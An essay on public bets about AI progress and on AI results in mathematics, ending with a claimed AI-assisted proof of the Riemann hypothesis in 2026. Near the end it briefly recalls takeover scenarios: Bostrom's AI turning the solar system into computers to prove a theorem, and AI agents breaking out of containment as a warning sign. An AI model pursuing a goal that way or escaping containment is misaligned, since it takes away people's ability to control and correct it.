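Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University who often bets on his opinions, gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 labour economics exam and graded its answers a D. In *AI Bet!* (2023), he argued that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised, and that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, disagreed and bet him $500 at even odds in January 2023.

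By 30 January 2029, Caplan has to give his six most recent midterm exams to an AI that Barnett chooses. The AI gets one attempt at each, and Caplan marks its answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins the bet if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five. If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the marking unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can replace that exam with an older one. Barnett paid his $500 at the start, and Caplan keeps it unless he loses.

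GPT-4 came out two months later, and a reader of Caplan's blog gave it the exam on which ChatGPT had done poorly. Caplan scored it 73 out of 100, an A, which would have placed it fourth in his class. He had expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He first thought that GPT-4 had been trained on his own blog post, but friends who knew the field told him that it had not. That autumn he tried GPT-4 on a new exam. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it scored 74, when 50 was enough for an A.

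Caplan did not concede the bet, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. Those numbers show how far he had moved. If an AI gets an A on each exam with probability p, and the exams are independent, it gets at least five A's out of six with probability

6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

If an AI is equally likely to get an A or a B on each exam, Barnett has about an 11% chance of winning the bet. For Caplan's chance to be 10–15%, the AI's chance of an A on each exam has to be around 90%. One exam had moved Caplan from expecting an A half the time in 2029 to expecting one nearly every time. Barnett was more cautious. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he marked the first exam himself and also gave it an A, but the margin was small, so he was not yet sure that GPT-4 could win him the bet.

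Caplan has little reason to settle early, and he joked that inflation was eroding what he would have to repay. But he had already said publicly, within three months, that AI was an exception to his rule about new technologies, and that statement matters more than when he pays.

### A raven with a key in its beak

In 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, found that the image generator DALL-E 2 muddled the details when he asked it to design stained glass windows. He guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems within months. A reader called Vitor replied that the failures showed the lack of an "actual internal world model". He said that truly solving them seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general intelligence, and offered to bet.

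Alexander and his opponent bet $100 on whether an AI model could accurately draw pictures from five prompts. One was for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, and another was for a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. In June 2025, the best available model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

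After three months, Alexander announced that he had won the bet, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen would not draw people, so he had asked for robots instead. Many readers thought some other details were wrong too, and he withdrew the claim. In 2025, shortly before the deadline, OpenAI's GPT-4o met the terms without any substitutions.

Alexander was right about where image generators were heading, though it took almost the whole three years and he had first spoken of months. It is less clear whether Vitor was wrong about world models, because the terms were generous to Alexander. He needed one good picture in ten tries for at least three of the five prompts. A model that got each scene right in only one picture out of ten would have a 65% chance of succeeding on each prompt, and so a 77% chance of winning him the bet.

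Alexander had said he was confident because of a pattern he saw in arguments about AI. A critic, usually Marcus, shows that a new system fails at something trivial and concludes that the task needs true intelligence. A bigger system then does the task, and the critics find a slightly harder one. Alexander added that Marcus could still be right that language models lack some kind of intelligence, but argued that none of the failures Marcus had published were evidence for it, since the next model corrected them.

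### Barnett on the other side

Barnett had been sceptical of short AI timelines nine months before he bet against Caplan. In April 2022, a forum post put the chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability in three to seven years at more than 30%. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu called this strongly overstated and offered to bet that no more than one of seven milestones would be reached by 2026, at even odds, or by 2030, at 3:1 in their favour. Besiroglu, an Epoch AI co-founder, also bet against Mike Knoop of the ARC Prize.

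Two people accepted the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 version. Within a year, Barnett decided that nearly all the milestones were badly chosen.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing alone scores 25%, and results were improving fast |
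| A training run with 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of hardware | The existing trend would reach this in about three and a half years |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming benchmark | Incorrect programs could pass its checks |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold was probably easier than he had heard |
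| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at near-human speed | He still thought he was right |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles from Tesla's self-driving software | Many people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

MATH was the first part of the bet to worry Barnett. In mid-2022 Google's Minerva raised the best score from 6.9% to about 50%. Barnett had relied on other people's descriptions of the dataset, including its creators', which made it sound very hard. He then downloaded it and found many problems that only required plugging numbers into a formula. He also noticed that the old record belonged to a version of GPT-2, so nobody had yet tried a large model properly. He lowered his estimated chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030, but said he had learned mainly that MATH was easy, and much less about language models' mathematical ability.

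An explanation like this can hide a moved goalpost. The flaws Barnett described were real and would have made the test weak no matter who passed it, but he looked for them only after a machine had done well. One commenter tested the explanation by offering to replace MATH, on the same terms, with something closer to what Barnett had believed it was. Barnett declined, saying that he knew of no good substitute and had been careless enough already.

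Barnett conceded in March 2023, two days after the release of GPT-4 and almost three years before the first deadline, though he did not think he had technically lost. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023. They were right to concede. About three years after the offer, AI systems had passed the benchmark and mathematics milestones, though the dishwashing robot and Tesla's software had not reached theirs.

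Barnett changed his mind less about the question behind the bet. His median date for AI that radically changes the human condition went from about 2070 to 2047. A reader argued that he should now accept the original post's forecast of three to seven years, since he had offered the bet in reply to it. Barnett answered that regulation, war and other obstacles could keep impressive software from changing the world for a long time. He had made much the same argument when he offered the bet, so he did not invent it to excuse a defeat. But he and Besiroglu had never written down what they would believe about short timelines if they lost, so he was free to decide afterwards.

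### Gold at the Olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagree about how abruptly AI will advance, agreed in advance on some terms of a bet. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), in which the world's best school students attempt six problems over two days. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance.

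Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money. Christiano proposed that Yudkowsky should gain one "bit" of credit if an AI won a gold medal, meaning that observers who had trusted the two men equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, because Yudkowsky had given the event a 16% probability and Christiano 8%. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain much less, a factor of 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1. He later agreed with a reader that doubling was too large an adjustment for a question that each man had thought about for a few hours at most.

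Christiano also wrote down how a gold would change his other beliefs:

- His probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%.
- His probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, might rise from 30% to 50%.
- If an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, he would move in the same direction but less far.

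In July 2025 Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. The outcome could still be disputed because Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, preferred the stricter condition that someone had built the AI before the contest. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

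Neither model solved the sixth problem. Christiano had given an AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, so this was the partial result he had described three years earlier. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) concluded that the gold medals revealed little progress, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do and the sixth was far harder. In 2022, a commenter who had helped run a similar competition had warned Christiano that this could happen, citing the 2015 contest, where a program with specialized methods for geometry and equations might have solved five problems but would have had no chance of solving the sixth.

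Yudkowsky won, but he had given AI only a 16% chance of succeeding. The result is better evidence that both men underestimated AI than that either understood how it would develop.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (30 December 2024) sets out a bet between Marcus and Brundage, who had left OpenAI that October after six years there. If AI can do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. They agree that doing eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

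A panel of judges acceptable to both men will decide the bet, and can take months to do so. The ten tasks must not require ten completely separate systems, though people may adapt a system to a task to some extent. The judges are to assess whether each task is feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. They should not count a task as failed merely because nobody has tried it.

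Four of the tasks, about films, novels, code and proofs, come from a list that Marcus and Ernest Davis drew up in 2022. That list also included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, but Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, so a delay in robotics cannot decide the bet.

In September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero", but he gave no task-by-task verdict. Taylor had been slightly more generous at the end of 2025, judging in *2025 in AI predictions* that AI could perhaps pass the test on novels. She also found that Marcus had correctly forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by then. The case for a higher count has since become stronger. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a staff member at the AI evaluation group METR,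 reports that agents have written, though "not perfectly", a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

| Task | Evidence by December 2026 | What the judges must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Leading models still misread some pictures that people find easy | How to test for knowing when to laugh |
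| Answer questions about a new novel, going beyond the literal text | Perhaps passed by the end of 2025, according to Taylor | How many mistakes "reliably" allows |
| Write engaging obituaries and short biographies without obvious hallucinations | Models write them fluently, but Marcus objects that they still make things up | Whether one false detail is a failure |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the games of ARC-AGI-3 with its reasoning preserved | Whether simple grid games can stand for video games in general |
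| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Lawyers have filed briefs containing cases that chatbots invented | Whether the system may check every case in a legal database |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description | A browser and a C compiler, both with flaws | What counts as a bug |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, fiction and non-fiction | No book by an AI has won the prize | Whose taste counts |
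| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | No screenplay by an AI has won the award | Whose taste counts |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discoveries | AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics | Whether mathematics counts, and how much people may help |
| Turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check | AI has done this for many research proofs | Which papers to use, and how much background they may need |

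A lenient judge could already accept the novels, the games, the proofs and perhaps the code, but a strict one could accept none, because hardly anyone has run the tests as the bet describes them. Marcus's "zero" is closer to the strict reading, but it counts what AI has demonstrably solved, whereas the judges have to decide what AI could do with a million dollars and ten weeks of work. He also distrusts the evidence a lenient judge would use. He and two colleagues complain in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people confuse high benchmark scores, which companies can often game, with real-world flexibility.

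Brundage needs eight of the ten tasks to win. If the judges give him the film, the novels, the obituaries, the games, the briefs, the code and the proofs, he has seven and still needs the book, the screenplay or the scientific discovery. An early commenter observed that few people could do any of those three, and that a machine that could would be well beyond what the commenter meant by AGI.

### "Reliably", "arbitrary" and "Pulitzer-caliber"

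Marcus and Brundage used familiar words that people can apply very differently. The tasks about novels and code use "reliably" without giving a number. Google's test of easy questions measured both how often a model was right on a single try and how often it was right on every try, and either could count as reliability. A system that is right 98% of the time would make, on average, one mistake in fifty questions about a novel. An attentive human reader might make as many, but the bet gives no human score for comparison.

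The "bug-free" requirement is even stricter, because programs of 10,000 lines written by people nearly always contain bugs. Most professional programmers would fail it if it were taken literally. The task becomes much easier if the judges accept code that passes a thorough set of tests.

"Pulitzer-caliber" could mean a book that deserves to win, one that deserves to be a finalist, or one that experienced critics could not tell from past winners. Readers may mark a book down once they know a machine wrote it, so the judges would need to decide whether to conceal the author. The wording requires both fiction and non-fiction. Prize-winning non-fiction often depends on interviews and archives, and the AI would have to do that research with "little or no human involvement".

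Marcus and Brundage clarified one of the vague terms in their bet. The mathematician Daniel Litt, who has his own bet with Besiroglu about AI writing papers in number theory, raised concerns about the phrase "arbitrary proofs". Many proofs rely on results that are not yet in computer libraries of formal mathematics, so a system might have to translate a whole field before it could start on the paper itself. After discussing this with Davis, who had framed the task, Marcus and Brundage limited it to proofs that use material already in those libraries or that need only a few more pages of reading. They have not yet said how many pages. The system must succeed on all 20 papers, drawn from different areas.

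The amendment made the papers easier but set a very high threshold. A system that succeeds with each paper 95% of the time, independently, would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. At 99% per paper, that rises to 82%, and an even chance requires about 97%. Twenty out of twenty is a reasonable reading of "arbitrary", which suggests that the system should handle any proof, but few would demand such a record from a human mathematician. Both bettors accepted the change while the outcome was still open, so neither can complain that the other changed the terms unfairly.

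### A million dollars for Elon Musk

Marcus has had less success getting enthusiasts more famous than Brundage to bet. In May 2022 Musk wrote that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 at even stakes that it would not arrive by then, and proposed the list of five tests that includes the cook. AI would have to pass three of them for Musk to win. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched the money, and other experts brought the pool to $500,000 (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*). Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet alongside Kapor and Kurzweil's wager on the Turing test, but Musk did not answer.

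Marcus offered to bet $1 million against Musk's April 2024 guess about the end of 2025, and the entrepreneur Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. Musk did not answer, and neither did his staff when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. On 31 August 2026, Musk forecast that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet another $1 million, and Musk again did not reply.

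Wadhwa and Marcus argued that Musk should either take the bet or admit that his forecasts were hunches. His silence is only weak evidence that they were, because even $10 million is trivial to him and a very public bet would give a critic attention. Marcus wrote in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* (2024) that he would not have taken the bet in Musk's place either, because the claim was so strong that it was almost certain to be false. Musk's latest forecast has the same deadline as the bet with Brundage, and all ten tasks in that bet are digital, so Brundage should win easily if Musk is right.

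### What the odds and the stakes hide

People who bet on something don't necessarily expect it to happen. Someone who risks R to win W breaks even on average if their chance of winning is R / (R + W), and any higher chance makes the bet worth taking.

| Bettor | Risked | Could win | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan | $500 | $500 | 50% |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, 2026 version | $500 | $500 | 50% |
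| Barnett and Besiroglu, 2030 version | $500 | $1,500 | 25% |
| Helm-Burger | $1,500 | $500 | 75% |

Barnett wrote at the time that he expected to lose the 2030 version, but he took it because he thought his chance of winning was better than one in four. Many readers took the offer as a confident denial that AGI was near. Others pointed out that it hardly contradicted the post it answered. Someone who gives short timelines a 30% chance has no reason to accept a bet that is worth taking only above 50% or 75%, unless they think the milestones are much more likely than AGI. Barnett replied that they should think so, because the milestones fell well short of AGI.

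The same formula fits this bet badly, because both men have promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins. Brundage will give away $20,000 even if he is right, and the result decides only who picks the charity. If the formula did apply, Brundage would need to be at least 91% sure of winning and Marcus at least 9%. Marcus asked readers not to infer from the odds that he lacked confidence, and rightly, since 9% is only a minimum. In January 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus put his chance of winning at 83% in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, based on just 54 forecasters. In 2025 Brundage still expected something "pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027.

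Most of the stakes are too small to matter much to the bettors compared with their reputations. Barnett worried that losing would destroy his credibility over a claim he had never been very sure of. Caplan (2016) prompted discussion of a similar complaint from the economist Tyler Cowen, who had lost a bet to Caplan about unemployment and felt that the ending had become a matter of the two men's relative status. One reader thought the complaint would have been more convincing before Cowen lost. In a larger bet, the philosopher William MacAskill has put $10,000 against $40,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll on whether economic growth will speed up sharply, as measured by official US statistics. At those odds, MacAskill needs only a 20% chance of winning to break even on average.

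People who expect AGI soon also have reasons not to bet on it. If it kills everyone, they cannot collect, and if it makes everyone rich, the winnings hardly matter. Helm-Burger stood to gain a third of his stake over almost eight years, which is under 4% a year even if he was certain to win. Caplan and Yudkowsky solved the problem of collecting in an earlier bet on the end of the world. Caplan paid Yudkowsky in advance, and Yudkowsky will pay back a larger sum if humanity is still here in 2030. Barnett was surprised that so few people accepted his offer to bet, whose terms he came to think very generous. A commenter suspected that many who talked about short timelines did not believe in them, but the poor return may explain just as well why so few accepted.

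The people who bet don't represent sceptics or enthusiasts in general. Most belong to a small circle of bloggers, economists and forecasters who admire betting, and some made more than one bet, including Barnett, who bet on both sides. Their results also depend on the same few advances. GPT-4 led Caplan to change his mind and Barnett to concede in the same month, so the sceptics' losses are weaker evidence than the same number of independent losses would be.

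## What was said about AI and mathematics, before and after?

In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would reach various milestones. One was solving an unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. In November, a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem.

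People could argue about what these results meant because most earlier claims had left so much unspecified. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) presents the general claim as a sentence with blanks to fill in: soon, some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of quality. Most of the public debate has been about which versions of that sentence are true.

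### Who had filled in the blanks?

Daniel Litt, the Toronto mathematician who questioned the wording of Marcus and Brundage's bet, specified nearly all the terms of his own. In March 2025 he thought people were badly overselling AI. He joked that when you want to smell a flower, AI will smell it for you, and "It'll be the flower too." Tamay Besiroglu took the other side of the bet, though he had bet against rapid progress three years earlier. Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*.

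| Blank | Litt and Besiroglu's answer |
|---|---|
| When | March 2030 |
| Expense | $100,000 of computing per paper |
| Human supervision | No detailed mathematical guidance |
| Task and field | Original research papers in number theory |
| Success rate | Repeatable, with no number given |
| Quality | That of papers in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2025, as judged by Litt |

Litt stood to lose $750 or win $250, so the bet was worth taking only if he was more than 75% sure. He thought AI would quite likely be involved in such a paper by 2030, but doubted that it would produce one on its own. He added that Besiroglu should win the bet if an AI autonomously proved something like the Riemann hypothesis.

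Marcus was less precise. In September 2024 he accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis (Häggström, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, 2026). He also dismissed a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as "pure fantasy". Todd counts Schmidt among the few people who predicted AI's progress in mathematics, but does not quote the forecast, so it is hard to tell whether Marcus was rejecting the claim about mathematics, the date or something broader. If Todd describes the forecast fairly, Marcus turned out to be wrong about the mathematics within about fifteen months.

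Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis itself stayed cautious until the last few days. In October 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao suggested 2050, and the central estimate on Metaculus was 2035 only days before the proof. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Claude, when asked, put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%. At a dinner the night before the news broke, someone guessed that a proof was still several years away. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore, as he recounts in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

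### Sixteen months of results

| Date | Result | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Experimental models from Google and OpenAI |
| February 2026 | Up to eight of ten research questions in First Proof | Models from Google and OpenAI, with some doubt about human help |
| May 2026 | Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture | An unreleased OpenAI model |
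| July 2026 | Resolution of the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939 | Claude Fable 5 |
| September 2026 | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | 10,000 AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians |
| October 2026 | 722 manuscripts on open problems | An unreleased OpenAI model |
| November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, with Claude |

Olympiad problems have known answers, so eleven mathematicians set up First Proof to test AI on research. They took ten lemmas, which are intermediate results used to prove a theorem, from their own unreleased papers and gave everyone a week to prove them. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that OpenAI's model proved five and Google's proved six, though experts disagreed about one of those. In the team's own trials, the best public models had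 proved only two. Google and OpenAI may have had better models, or mathematicians may have helped those models without disclosing it. Google said there was "absolutely no human intervention". Litt was impressed, but noted that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

The Erdős result was the first that mathematicians compared with their own best work. The problem is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and Erdős had guessed that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. A contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) said they would have recommended the paper to the *Annals* "without any hesitation" if a person had written it. The same contributor bet that AI would soon solve many problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected.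 The forecast gave no date or number, but it proved correct over the rest of the year.

Sceptics made narrower claims that summer. An August essay on Schneier on Security, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, acknowledged results at the level of PhD researchers but called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". That month, Anthropic reported telling Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, which would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Claude gave up, but it raised the known minimum proportion of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. An expert told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from its approaches to the full problem. The expert may well have been right about those approaches,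 because Alpöge's timeline of the eventual proof starts with a result that OpenAI released in October.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Millennium problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI's agents found that it can, at least if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The computing cost at least $15 million, 150 times the budget in Litt's bet. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution in November.

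They did so on 20 November, the day Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

### Litt concedes early

First Proof had already changed Litt's mind. In a February essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, he wrote of his bet, "I now expect to lose." He also admitted that he had misjudged the models that already existed. He thought his earlier comments had been cautious enough in substance but too dismissive in tone.

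Litt conceded in early August, three and a half years before the deadline and days after OpenAI published solutions to ten open questions. No AI paper had yet appeared in the *Annals*, but he told Be Giant, in *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, that he expected one very soon. In 2025 the models had far more mathematical knowledge than any mathematician but did not do good mathematics, so he had assumed that they lacked several necessary abilities. They acquired some of these faster than he expected and turned out not to need others, because they could compensate with abilities no person has.

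Litt had imagined that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any *Annals* paper, which he now says is "definitely not true". The best AI work covers what he calls a fairly small sliver of mathematics. As the judge, he could have used this to avoid conceding, since the bet required a repeatable ability in number theory. But he had raised almost exactly this case when he made the bet, writing that he was unsure what to do if models produced great papers in some parts of number theory and not others, and that he would lean towards giving Besiroglu the win. Making one of the bettors the judge was the weakest part of the terms, but Litt ruled against himself.

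### How much of the proof was Claude's?

Marcus accepted the Riemann result and called it "truly, genuinely amazing". But in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he objected to people who said that AI had done it alone. Alpöge had guided Claude extensively, and as far as Marcus could tell, current AI could not have done it without that guidance.

Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, supports part of this. Alpöge had seen that two quite different ideas might combine in a simplified version of the problem, and he led Claude to the matching situation in the real one. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." For example, the argument links a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain should be. Alpöge expected the answer to make mathematicians fall out of their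 chairs. The listed advances took just under six weeks.

So a person chose the direction and Claude did most of the work. We don't know whether Claude could also have chosen the direction, because nobody has tried this without Alpöge. Results on another set of problems give Marcus some support. Epoch AI keeps a list of open research problems graded by importance, and *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by autumn ten of the 49 had been solved, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI. The only "breakthrough" and the only "major advance" among the ten were both solved by people working with AI. This is weak evidence because there are so few cases, but it fits the idea that human guidance still mattered most on the most important problems.

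Marcus also argued that success in mathematics may not carry over to other fields. Claude relied on Lean to check its steps and on Mathlib, which many people had spent years building, and fields such as medicine and business have nothing like them. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, a feat of brute force that he thinks generalized to little else. Buckmaster had also called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", according to Scientific American, but he saw it as a reason for mathematicians to take their time and seriously discuss what to do next.

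Marcus had made this argument before November. In 2024 he predicted that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields. In May 2026, *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, published on Marcus on AI, likened OpenAI's focus on mathematics to a drunk searching for his keys under a streetlight. But his November essay mentions the 2024 prediction that came true and leaves out his complaint, from the same year, about the OpenAI employee, so a reader would think the proof had gone much as he expected. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that Marcus also helped spread a claim, by a woman who describes herself as a physics student, that the code does not prove the hypothesis. The experts who checked the proof found no such flaw.

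His complaint about OpenAI's October manuscripts was stronger. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026), he pointed out that the company had not explained its method or said how often it failed. He wrote that the system could be a real step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean with no generality at all. It soon emerged that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and had solved or made progress on 372, or about 9%. The failure rate was high, but these were problems that people had not solved, and a single prompt leaves little room for human guidance. Marcus did not say what success rate, or what result outside mathematics, would persuade him that the system was a step towards AGI.

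### Does a proof have to be understood?

Alpöge published no readable version of the proof. He first said that one would run to over 250,000 pages, which Marcus cited as a sign of inelegance. Alpöge later admitted that the number was a joke and the true length was about 60,000 pages, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician who had been working on his own proof without AI, had a draft of under 1,000 pages, which other mathematicians were still checking.

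The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that such a result lacks what makes proofs valuable. For most of history, they argue, nobody could prove a theorem without understanding the ideas that make it true. Those ideas could then be shared, and anyone who followed the argument had their own reasons to believe the theorem. A proof that only a computer can follow may be correct, but it doesn't give people that understanding.

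Mathematicians had this argument fifty years ago, after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Appel and Haken used a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases, too many to check by hand. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting such a proof meant changing the idea of proof itself. In a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston wrote that few people had really doubted the theorem, but that they also wanted to understand why it was true.

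The view was also circulating just before the big AI results. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), published a month before the Erdős disproof, opens with Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Klainerman (2026) was therefore repeating an old position when he wrote in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, a month after Navier–Stokes, that the creative core of mathematics lies in discovering and understanding concepts.

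But Thurston asked for understanding in addition to a proof. The philosophers' title puts "proof" in quotation marks, which suggests that there is no proof without understanding. Most mathematicians did not draw that conclusion about the four-colour theorem. Someone who calls Appel and Haken's result a theorem needs a further reason to withhold the word from Alpöge and Claude's. The length of the proof may be one, but the Lean check was designed to deal with that.

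The objection also applies much more to some AI proofs than to others. In January 2026 Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, and two colleagues published a geometry result they had reached with Google's models. Vakil told Quanta Magazine for *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* that the AI's proof of a simpler case was "very elegant, correct, beautifully written". The proof revealed a structure that showed them how the general argument should go. De Toffoli and Duede's objection to the Riemann proof should no longer apply if people simplify the proof enormously, as Alpöge expects.

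Litt's example shows that someone can value understanding and still concede that a machine has done the proving. He lost his bet without giving up the view, expressed in his February essay, that mathematicians' job is to understand things. In the essay, he imagined them finding a library of every possible proof, written by superintelligent AIs. He wrote that they would be thrilled and get straight to work, because they would still have the proofs to understand.

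Within a week of the Riemann proof, a researcher told Häggström that AI is of course incapable of real creativity, which is why no AI has ever come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, calls this moving the goalposts. Litt had already wondered in February whether an LLM could "ask the right question" or invent a major new concept, but he added, "Could I? Could you?" Litt treated this as a high bar that AI need not clear to be useful, while the researcher used it to argue that AI lacks creativity, even though nearly every mathematician would also fail to clear it.

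### Was the Riemann hypothesis a warning sign?

Eliezer Yudkowsky reacted to the proof with alarm. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that for three decades people had singled out this one mathematical problem as the early warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

In 2024 Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that if it happened, mathematicians' jobs "will be the least of our problems". According to *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026), Yudkowsky described solving the hypothesis as a dangerous threshold in a December 2024 post.

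The rest of Yudkowsky's claim is harder to support. The best-known older example is in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computers to help it think. Bostrom used the example to warn about giving a powerful AI a careless goal, not to discuss what a proof would reveal. Häggström remembered a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander as another example, but when he checked, he found that it used a different problem, P versus NP. His honest mistake suggests that people might now easily remember the Riemann hypothesis as the warning sign when they had talked about famous problems in general.

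Aaronson remembers the warning in that more general form. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026), written after Navier–Stokes, he recalls what he and other sceptical computer scientists used to say about twenty years ago. They said that if AI were ever going to take over, there would be plenty of signs first, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and AIs solving Millennium problems, and that would be the time to panic. This is his later recollection, not a record from the time, but he holds himself to it. He writes that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that he himself was wrong. He describes his current position as the sceptical one of 2006, updated for the news, and writes it out as more than a hundred capital A's.

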